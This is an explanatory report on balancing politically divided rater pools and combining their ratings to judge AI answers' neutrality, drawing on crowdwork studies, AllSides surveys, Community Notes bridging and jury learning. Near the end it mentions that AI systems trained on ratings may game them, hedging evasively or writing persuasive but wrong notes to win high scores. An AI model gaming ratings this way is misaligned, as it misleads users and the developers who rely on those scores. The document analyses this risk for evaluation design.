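American crowdwork platforms lean left, though usually by less than 80 to 20. Among the Mechanical Turk workers in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), 58% were Democrats and 31% were Republicans, counting leaners. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), which used about 600 workers, the figures were 47% and 22.5%. If Democrats and Republicans shift their ratings by 0.5 in opposite directions and other raters don't shift, these pools would give a fair answer average scores of +0.14 and +0.12. The imbalance varies a good deal between samples. *Directionality of information flow and echoes without chambers* lists Mechanical Turk studies in which the Republican share ranged from 25.6% to 40.3%.

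Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, has a similar lean. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found the Prolific sample more liberal, more educated and more experienced with AI. A political quota doesn't correct for the difference in AI experience, and people who use chatbots every day may judge their answers differently from people who don't.

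Researchers can recruit more conservatives by paying them more. *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) calls recruiting them on Mechanical Turk "slow and expensive". For PARETO, Stray and colleagues aimed for a sample of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within days at $2.25 per person. The researchers then reopened the survey to conservatives only and raised the fee to $3.00. Participants had told Prolific their politics beforehand, which made it hard for a liberal to pose as a conservative for the extra money.

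Prolific now sells American and British samples that match the population's political affiliations, but raters in matched samples may answer less carefully. According to a summary of *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, sources that rely on demographic quotas represented Americans better but produced less careful answers, largely because more of their respondents were on mobile phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative.

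Outsiders know much less about the people who rate answers for AI companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main neutrality scores come from AI graders, so they have no breakdown by party or side. The people whose ratings go into training may not resemble Mechanical Turk workers, since a company may hire people abroad who support no American party. Federal agencies could ask vendors about their bias evaluations and their raters' politics.

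Academic researchers don't always collect information about raters' politics either. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators labelled anti-immigrant comments on German TikTok. The paper gives their ages, sex, ethnicity and first languages, but the researchers didn't screen them for political orientation and acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Which groups to balance

A pool that is fairly balanced by party can still be badly unbalanced on a particular issue. Of the 200 Mechanical Turk workers in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 46% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans. But 85% wanted the government to increase environmental regulation to prevent climate change, and only 9% disagreed. With a shift of 0.5, the party gap would produce an error of 0.09, and the gap on regulation an error of 0.38. Recruiting more Republicans would help only a little,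 because most of the Republicans in this sample can't have been among the 9% who disagreed.

Balancing by side is more accurate but harder to arrange, because platforms generally know their members' party but not their views on carbon taxes. Finding 50 opponents in a population like this one would mean screening about 550 people. Stray and colleagues compromised. They recruited on general ideology, which helped even out the sides, and then grouped participants by their position on each issue. They asked for that position just before showing the answer, which might have reminded people which side they were on. A company with a permanent pool could reduce this risk by asking weeks earlier.

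Researchers who balance a rater pool by general politics have to decide who counts as a liberal or a conservative. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) counted people as liberal if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, as conservative if they leaned both conservative and Republican, and as moderate otherwise. Each item received eighteen ratings from each group. There were more liberals, so each moderate and conservative had to rate more items. Balancing the ratings this way can let a few conservatives with unusual opinions affect a large share of the scores.

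#### Equal shares or population shares

Suppose 70% of a country supports a policy and 30% opposes it, and raters on each side see a fair answer as leaning 0.5 towards the other side. A pool with the same shares will rate that answer, on average, as leaning 0.2 against the policy, so the developer will tilt it towards the majority. A pool with equal numbers from each side avoids this. Population shares are right for estimating how many members of the public will think the answer is slanted. A company can calculate both figures from a pool with equal numbers if it knows each side's share of the population.

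#### Independents

When a Democrat, a Republican and an independent rate by majority vote, the independent decides every yes-or-no label on which the other two disagree. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) used this method to label social media comments, with all three raters judging the same comments. If a company used it to judge slant, with the independent meant as a neutral referee, it would rely on one person's judgment for every answer that divided the partisans.

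Independents may not be neutral, either. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, 23% of the workers called themselves independents, but in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, where the researchers grouped people who leaned towards a party with its supporters, only 10% were independents. An independent can also have firm views on guns, and would then probably show a hostile shift too. If a company groups raters by side, the middle group should be people without a firm view on the issue, whatever their party.

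#### Countries with many parties

Giving each party equal weight works badly when there are many parties. Suppose three parties support a carbon tax, and a fourth, as large as the other three combined, opposes it. Supporters would get 75% of the weight, and with a shift of 0.5 the error would be 0.25. A party could also increase its influence by splitting in two. Giving each side of the issue equal weight avoids both problems, if each side's raters are drawn from its parties in proportion to their size.

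The main political division may be between a government's supporters and its critics rather than between left and right. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) sorts Bangladeshi news articles into government-leaning, government-critical and neutral. The researchers chose annotators from three academic backgrounds to bring in several perspectives, but the balance that matters for these labels is between the government's supporters and its critics, and a mix of degree subjects doesn't guarantee that.

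### A working example: AllSides' blind surveys

AllSides has to make most of these choices when it asks the public to rate news outlets. *Blind Bias Survey Results* (Mastrine, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which 1,181 people read headlines and the openings of articles from five outlets, without the outlets' names, and rated each outlet from left to right. AllSides reports the results on a scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right).

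Respondents placed themselves in one of five political groups. There were 354 in the centre but only 93 on the right. AllSides averaged the ratings within each group and then averaged the five results, so one person on the right had nearly four times the weight of one in the centre.

| Outlet | Left | Lean left | Centre | Lean right | Right | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | −5.30 | −5.10 | −5.36 | −6.72 | −5.88 | −5.67 |
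| Vox | −3.06 | −2.53 | −3.45 | −4.21 | −4.21 | −3.49 |
| Wall Street Journal | −2.61 | −1.87 | −2.67 | −3.70 | −2.93 | −2.76 |
| AllSides | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The Post Millennial | 5.96 | 5.85 | 4.54 | 3.97 | 2.91 | 4.65 |

The weights made little difference here because the survey already had similar numbers on the two sides, with 391 people left of centre and 436 right of centre. If each group had counted in proportion to its size in the whole sample, the scores for the four outlets other than AllSides would have changed by 0.06 or less. Weights also can't make the respondents typical of their groups. AllSides recruited all of them through its own emails and homepage, and people who follow a website about media bias probably think about the subject more than most people do.

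Respondents also reported their party, which gives some evidence on independents. Independents' average rating fell between those of Democrats and Republicans for every outlet except AllSides itself. But for the Wall Street Journal, MSNBC and Vox, their average was closer to the Republicans', so a company that used independents as its neutral point would have sided slightly with Republicans on those outlets.

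A balanced pool can disagree with experts, as happened with the Wall Street Journal. AllSides had rated the paper Center, but all five groups in the survey placed it left of centre, as did 70% of raters after weighting. Because the survey put the paper in the Lean Left category, staff carried out an editorial review. They found only minor signs of a left-wing lean, suggested that the survey had happened to include left-leaning content, and kept the Center rating but moved it slightly to the left.

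The staff may have been right, since respondents judged only a dozen pieces per outlet. Two of these covered the criminal charges against Donald Trump over the 2020 election and a defence bill with disputed Republican amendments, and respondents could have read news that was bad for Republicans as slant. However, the survey also included AllSides' coverage of both stories, and respondents placed AllSides near the centre. Mastrine and colleagues also say that the company's ratings reflect the average judgment of Americans, which is hard to reconcile with overruling 792 raters whose groups all agreed on the direction of the slant. An AI company that uses both a public pool and an expert review should decide in advance which one prevails.

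### Balanced crowds against fact-checkers

Researchers have tested politically balanced crowds on a related task, judging whether news is accurate. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Each of 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers read only the headline and opening of 20 articles before rating them, and half the workers also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

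The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. Small balanced crowds agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as closely. The average rating of eight people who saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average rating of twelve people who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. With 22 people who saw the publisher's name, the correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

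That is impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, but the comparison favors the crowd because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average, which is higher than the crowd's 0.66.

The crowd's makeup mattered less than one might expect. Crowds of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of 26 Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds of 26. Using only raters with above-average political knowledge didn't significantly improve agreement at that size either, though it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. In a large enough crowd, the weaker raters' mistakes tend to cancel out.

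*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported less favourable results, based on 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular articles, all collected within 72 hours of publication. According to *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), a single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Randomly chosen and ideologically balanced crowds both stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professional fact-checkers on the same articles.

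Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their articles came only from low-quality sources, and their participants received the whole article, not just the headline and opening. Facebook's set included mainstream sources, and many of its articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established. Raters who judge AI answers also read the full text, and they may get questions about news that broke the same day, so Sanderson and Tucker's less favourable study may be the better guide.

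#### Why neutrality is harder to check

In both studies, the researchers could compare crowds against a standard from outside the pool, the ratings of fact-checkers. That standard was imperfect, since Allen and colleagues found that their fact-checkers agreed less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69), and cite a study in which 70% of Republicans called fact-checkers biased. But people who disagree about a fact, such as whether a senator voted for a bill, can check the record.

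No record shows how much space an answer should give to victims' families. If a company chose raters for agreeing with a panel of political scientists, it would be choosing people who share the panel's idea of the centre. Allen and colleagues saw a similar danger even in judging accuracy, so they didn't pay participants for agreeing with the fact-checkers. Doing so would have opened the crowd to the same accusations of liberal bias that fact-checkers face.

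They also expect partisan bias to cancel out in a balanced crowd because they think it is probably symmetric. For accuracy, researchers can test this by comparing the crowd's average with the fact-checkers' ratings. For neutrality, researchers can check whether two pools recruited the same way give the same score, or whether raters notice deliberately added slant. Neither check shows that the two sides' biases are equal in size, so a pool could give consistent scores and still misjudge which answers are neutral.

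### Moderates, experts or committed partisans

Moderates are the safest choice if recruitment is likely to produce an unbalanced pool. If they have a hostile shift of only 0.1, even an 80/20 pool will misjudge a fair answer by 0.06. In AllSides' survey, the centre group's ratings were within about 0.4 points of the five-group average for every outlet. AllSides could have got similar scores from that group alone, but it would not have learned that Democrats rated The Post Millennial 2.1 points further right than Republicans did. The label "moderate" can also mislead. The definition in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* includes a liberal Republican with strong opinions about abortion.

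Experts are more likely to notice a missing argument, and political knowledge helped in both fact-checking studies. But the Beirut experiment suggested that well-informed partisans may also disagree most about which way a text leans, and when two groups' judgments move further apart, at least one group must be getting less accurate.

The case for including committed partisans comes from research on spotting false news. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines (30 false, 30 true and 20 about entertainment) and asked them to flag the false ones and explain why. They scored each participant's political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, extremity of views and political knowledge.

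The more motivated half of participants wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The less motivated half wrote 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. The more motivated half was also more biased: more of their flags were on headlines that hurt their own side. Even so, whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which side it helped. Across all participants, compared with the odds of flagging a false headline that hurt their side, the odds were about 21% lower for a false headline that suited their side and 79% lower for a true headline that hurt it.

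The signal detection formulas from the previous section can separate skill from willingness to flag. The motivated half flagged 22% of the false headlines and 4% of the rest, a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.99. The other half flagged 9% of the false headlines and 3% of the rest, a *d′* of about 0.49. Differences in effort probably explain some of that gap, since 31% of all participants flagged nothing.

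The researchers found less of an advantage on Community Notes, where users of X (then Twitter) flag misleading posts and add context. The more politically extreme users wrote about twice as many flags as the less extreme users. Among 461 posts that professionals also checked, 79% of each group's flags were on posts the professionals considered misleading. The later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, argues that political and accuracy motives operate separately, so a person can be strongly motivated by both.

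Stray and colleagues cite this work in support of their view that each side will catch the other's misleading arguments, but it applies only partly to judging slant. Much of the partisans' value came from the number of flags they volunteered, and paid raters have to judge every answer anyway. The partisans' accuracy also depended on there being a fact to get right. Someone who suspects an unwelcome headline may still know, or find out, that it is true, but has no comparable fact to check when they suspect a balanced answer of slant. A larger hostile shift makes that suspicion more likely. If committed partisans shift by a full point, an 80/20 pool's error doubles to 0.6, and any difference between the two sides' shifts is likely to be larger too.

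The benefit should carry over best to faults that other people can verify. An opponent of gun control may be the first to notice that an answer leaves out self-defence, and anyone can then check whether it does. A company could ask committed partisans from each side to list missing arguments and loaded phrases, then have a broader, politically balanced pool rate the slant. Community Notes divides the work similarly. According to Martel and colleagues, contributors write the notes, other users rate them, and X now selects notes by bridging, which favours notes approved by people who usually disagree.

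## How to combine the ratings of a divided pool

Suppose a company shows two AI answers to 100 raters from each side of a contested question. Ninety raters on one side and 30 on the other approve of answer P, while 60 on each side approve of answer Q. Average approval is 60% for both answers, although P suits one side better. The company's rule for combining the ratings determines whether the scores reflect that difference.

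| Rule | Answer P | Answer Q | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean approval | 60% | 60% | More approval from anyone |
| Majority vote | Passes, 120 to 80 | Passes, 120 to 80 | Getting past half of the pool |
| Lowest approval on any side | 30% | 60% | More approval from the less satisfied side |
| Separate scores | 90% and 30% | 60% and 60% | No single score to raise |

When ratings are averaged, gains on one side make up for losses on the other. The average also depends on how many raters come from each side. If 70% of the raters come from the side that likes P, P's average rises to 72% while Q's stays at 60%.

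A majority vote doesn't take the margin into account, so an answer can pass with almost no support from one side. With 100 raters on each side, an answer passes with 102 votes if everyone on one side and two people on the other approve of it. Scoring each answer by its approval rate on the side that likes it less prevents this, but doesn't require the two sides to approve equally. An answer with 62% approval on one side and 95% on the other would beat Q, as it would under maximum equal approval, because both sides like it more than Q.

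The survey by Stray and colleagues shows how much the rule for combining ratings can matter. Answers that argued only one side's case had a mean score of 0.61 across the two sides, almost level with 0.605 for Grok's default answers. Grok's default answers are well ahead under a rule that uses the lower of the two sides' scores, at 0.60 against 0.47 and 0.48 for the one-sided answers. The balanced answer comes first under both rules.

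Reporting a separate score for each side preserves the most information and lets readers combine the scores however they prefer. But a developer who has to choose between two draft models, or train a model on the ratings, still needs a rule for weighing one side's approval against the other's.

How a company should combine divided ratings depends partly on why it asked for them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments shape AI models. They can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If raters provide evidence, a company has reason to give accurate raters more weight, whatever their politics. If they have authority, one side's dislike of an answer isn't an error that the other side can correct by outvoting it. Coyne recommends splitting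 the task into dimensions and treating each according to the role that fits it. A company could then treat raters as sources of evidence on whether an answer is accurate and as authorities on whether it is neutral.

Pooling can also hide a smaller group's views when a company checks whether an AI grader can replace its raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. AI graders that followed the larger group usually passed a comparison with the pooled ratings, but those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

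### How bridging works in Community Notes

X's Community Notes uses bridging, which rewards a note for winning approval from people who usually disagree. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X doesn't ask the raters about their politics. Its software works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings themselves, using this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

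- The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings.
- The rater intercept is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
- The note intercept is the appeal that a note has regardless of the rater's viewpoint.
- The factors are positions on a line. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software looks for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It then uses the note intercept to decide whether to publish the note.

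Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters have a factor of +1. Ninety left-wing and ten right-wing raters judge two notes. Leaving the penalty aside, the results are:

| | Left-wing raters' average | Right-wing raters' average | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.00 |
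| Shared note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.40 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 for left-wing raters and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for right-wing raters. The factor term fully accounts for the left's high ratings, so the note's intercept stays at 0. The shared note has the same simple average, but the factors can't explain why both groups like it, so its intercept rises.

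X publishes a note as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40. The shared note just reaches this threshold. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as "not helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. Notes between the two thresholds need more ratings.

The penalty matters when only one side rates a note. If the ten right-wing raters hadn't rated the partisan note, the software would have no data showing that they disliked it. But the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors, so the software fits the ratings mostly with the factors. Of the 0.5 points by which the left's ratings exceed the overall mean, only about 0.08 would go to the note's intercept. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, a note that appeals to a narrow coalition gets a low intercept even if the coalition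 is large and unanimous.

#### Bridging and the two answers

If the two sides have factors of −1 and +1, this formula gives P and Q the same intercept, 0.10, because the intercept is then the average of the two sides' approval minus the overall mean. The formula corrects for an unbalanced pool, but it doesn't penalise an answer for dividing people.

The high threshold provides most of the protection against one-sided notes. To reach 0.40 in this example, a note needs an average of 0.9 across the two sides. No rating can exceed 1, so neither side's average can be below 0.8. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X also rejects notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction. A company that ranked AI answers by intercept without a threshold would lose this protection.

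The position of zero also matters. If the software placed one side at −0.5 and the other at +1, approval from the side at −0.5 would count twice as much in the intercept. If that side were the one that likes P, P would get 0.20 and Q would stay at 0.10.

#### Later changes

According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X has added to the basic formula separate models for particular topics and groups of users, a minimum number of helpful ratings, and filters for unreliable raters. X also now waits for more ratings before it confirms that a note is helpful. In November 2025 it began piloting a new scoring method after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

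### How often notes win approval from both sides

In 2022 Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Birdwatch, the pilot version of Twitter's Community Notes. Contributors were more likely to write critical notes about posts by members of the other party, and to rate a note unhelpful if a member of the other party had written it. The users' politics predicted these judgments far better than the content of the posts and notes did. A simple average of the ratings would therefore have depended heavily on which party's supporters rated a note.

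Few notes pass the bridging test. Selvam and colleagues found that 59.7% of all ratings up to January 2025 were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had been rated helpful overall. Disagreement is only part of the reason, since 88.1% of notes were still waiting for more ratings and 4.0% had been rated unhelpful. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85% in June 2026, but they left out notes with fewer than five ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that the share has risen.

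The share also varies by topic. X published 27.2% of the notes about scams and fraud, but 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Bridging may still find AI answers on immigration that both sides like, because an answer can present both cases, as PARETO's balanced answers did. A note tells readers that a post is misleading, which usually hurts one side.

Published notes seem to reduce sharing if they appear early. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours. Waiting for agreement also has other drawbacks. Andreou and Sirivianos describe a simulation in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes, and a study of 13 countries which concluded that the algorithm does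 too little about polarising posts around elections.

### Choosing a jury

Community Notes finds the sides in the data, while jury learning has the person using the ratings decide whose judgments should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Jury Learning* for toxic comments, another subject on which raters disagree. Their dataset had 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with five raters per comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

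The method has four steps:

1. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics.
2. A model predicts how each individual rater in the dataset would judge a new comment.
3. The software draws many juries with the chosen make-up and combines the predictions within each one, by majority vote for a yes-or-no label or by averaging for a score.
4. It reports the median jury's decision and how often the juries disagreed.

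Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and their choices changed 14% of the decisions. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the researchers' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

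To judge an AI answer about the death penalty, a company could choose a jury of six supporters and six opponents. It could choose a different jury for an answer about guns, which it couldn't do with a pool balanced only by party. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. If replacing one supporter with an opponent is enough, the company should not put much trust in the decision.

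But a balanced jury doesn't solve the problem of P and Q either. Averaging the approval of six jurors from each side would give both answers 60%. The company would still have to decide whether to average across the sides or use the lower of the two sides' scores. The jurors' ratings are also predictions. Taking the median protects against occasional errors, but not against a model that mispredicts a whole group's ratings, as happened with Feroz and Kunst's simulated conservatives.

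Researchers have since tried to preserve disagreement without asking anyone to choose a jury. AI developers often train an AI using a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with several. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a single model can only score the more popular answer higher, but three models out of five can do so, reproducing the split. A small group of models matched the split votes in four datasets better than any single model could. The method records how many people disagreed but not who they were, so it can't distinguish a 60–40 split between the two sides from one within each side.

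### Training AI on ratings from both sides

Community Notes has also become a place to test training AI on bridging scores. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI models should write notes while only humans rate them. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, much as jury learning does. The software would calculate the note's expected intercept from those predictions and reward the AI for raising it.

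X has since put parts of this into practice. Its AI note writer is trained using feedback from contributors. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown on X, mostly on posts where no human had proposed a note. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok drafts these notes and then revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

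So AI can write text that people who usually disagree find helpful, at least when the text corrects a post. But notes are short and often concern facts that raters can check. And the growth figure counts notes that passed X's test, which isn't an independent measure of neutrality.

Using the expected intercept as a reward would bring back the problem of P and Q. The AI's reward would rise whenever a change pleased one side more than it displeased the other, unless the developer also set a minimum for each side. Li and colleagues also worry that an AI trained for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong.

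### What could go wrong with neutrality ratings

#### One line may miss the division that matters

The basic Community Notes formula places every rater on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by adding a second and fitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings. The second line improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added very little. Raters' positions on the second line, learned from other topics, also predicted how they would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine.

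They interpret the original line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, though they had no direct measure of either. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Using both lines in the formula wouldn't have gotten more of these divisive notes published, because their intercepts were low either way. But it would have shown that one group strongly supported them, whereas the one-line formula made them look mildly unpopular with everyone.

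For AI answers, the opposite mistake, in which a divisive answer looks popular with everyone, is more worrying. This could happen on the death penalty, where a rater's party is a poor guide to their position. Suppose the software has learned a line that separates Democrats from Republicans, and 70% of the raters in each party oppose executions. If 90% of the opponents and 30% of the supporters approve of an answer that argues for abolition, its approval is 72% in both parties (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%). The software would record broad agreement between the parties and raise the intercept, without detecting the split between opponents and supporters of the death penalty.

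The evidence for a second line in Community Notes is strong, but none of these studies tested whether a learned line misjudges AI answers in this way. An AI company can avoid the risk by asking raters which side they take on each issue. This would also help with new raters, whom the standard formula treats as neutral until they have rated enough notes (*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, 2026).

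#### A small group can block an answer

If an answer's score is the lowest approval rate among the groups, a group with 5% of the population has as much power over the score as one with 50%. Adding groups also makes it more likely that at least one will be dissatisfied. If an answer has a 90% chance of satisfying each group, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of satisfying both groups when there are two, but only a 53% chance of satisfying all of them when there are six.

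Chance errors make this worse. Suppose every group's true approval of an answer is 0.70, but each group has only nine raters, whose average has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest group average will typically be about 0.64 with two groups and 0.57 with six, so the answer can seem to have offended one group even though all of them approve of it equally. A company that uses this rule therefore needs a minimum group size, and shouldn't compare scores based on different numbers of groups.

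These consequences follow from the arithmetic, but whether small groups would actually block good AI answers is conjecture. The survey by Stray and colleagues can't settle the question because they divided people into only two sides.

#### Raters can vote strategically

Evidence suggests that some Community Notes contributors rate strategically. Since September 2022, contributors have earned points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lost points when they don't, and new contributors need enough points before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% after. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their agreement with a note's viewpoint and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

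The researchers conclude that people in the minority began to vote with the majority to protect their privileges. That is plausible, but people would also rate less by viewpoint if they had become fairer. Elon Musk took over Twitter that same October, so the points system wasn't the only change. An AI company that paid raters for matching the final score would create the same incentive and have the same trouble telling conformity from fairness.

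Organised groups can also try to change the result. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the campaign caused this. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, showed that coordinated accounts could make a note appear to have support from both sides. X has since added defences.

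Coordinated voting is harder to organise among paid raters than among Community Notes contributors, because a company can assign answers to paid raters at random, while contributors choose what they rate. For AI answers, coordinated voting is so far only a conjecture, but a single rater can still exaggerate their ratings.

#### Evasive answers may score well

Li and colleagues warn that AI note writers may settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, though they haven't observed this. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes how other researchers guarded against this risk while training an AI to frame political topics evenly, using automated judges rather than human raters. They rewarded only helpful answers, and gave more reward for more even framing. Without the helpfulness requirement, the AI could have earned a high score by hedging.

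The risk is greatest if raters judge only slant, since a refusal such as answer C may show none. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, participants gave high ratings to 42% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 37% of default answers and 34% of one-sided ones. The balanced answers set out arguments for both sides, so participants weren't simply rewarding the least committed text. But they praised balanced answers for clarity less often than default answers, and the survey didn't include a deliberately evasive answer for comparison. A company could add an evasive answer, such as "People disagree about this", to each batch and check whether its scoring rule ever ranks it first.
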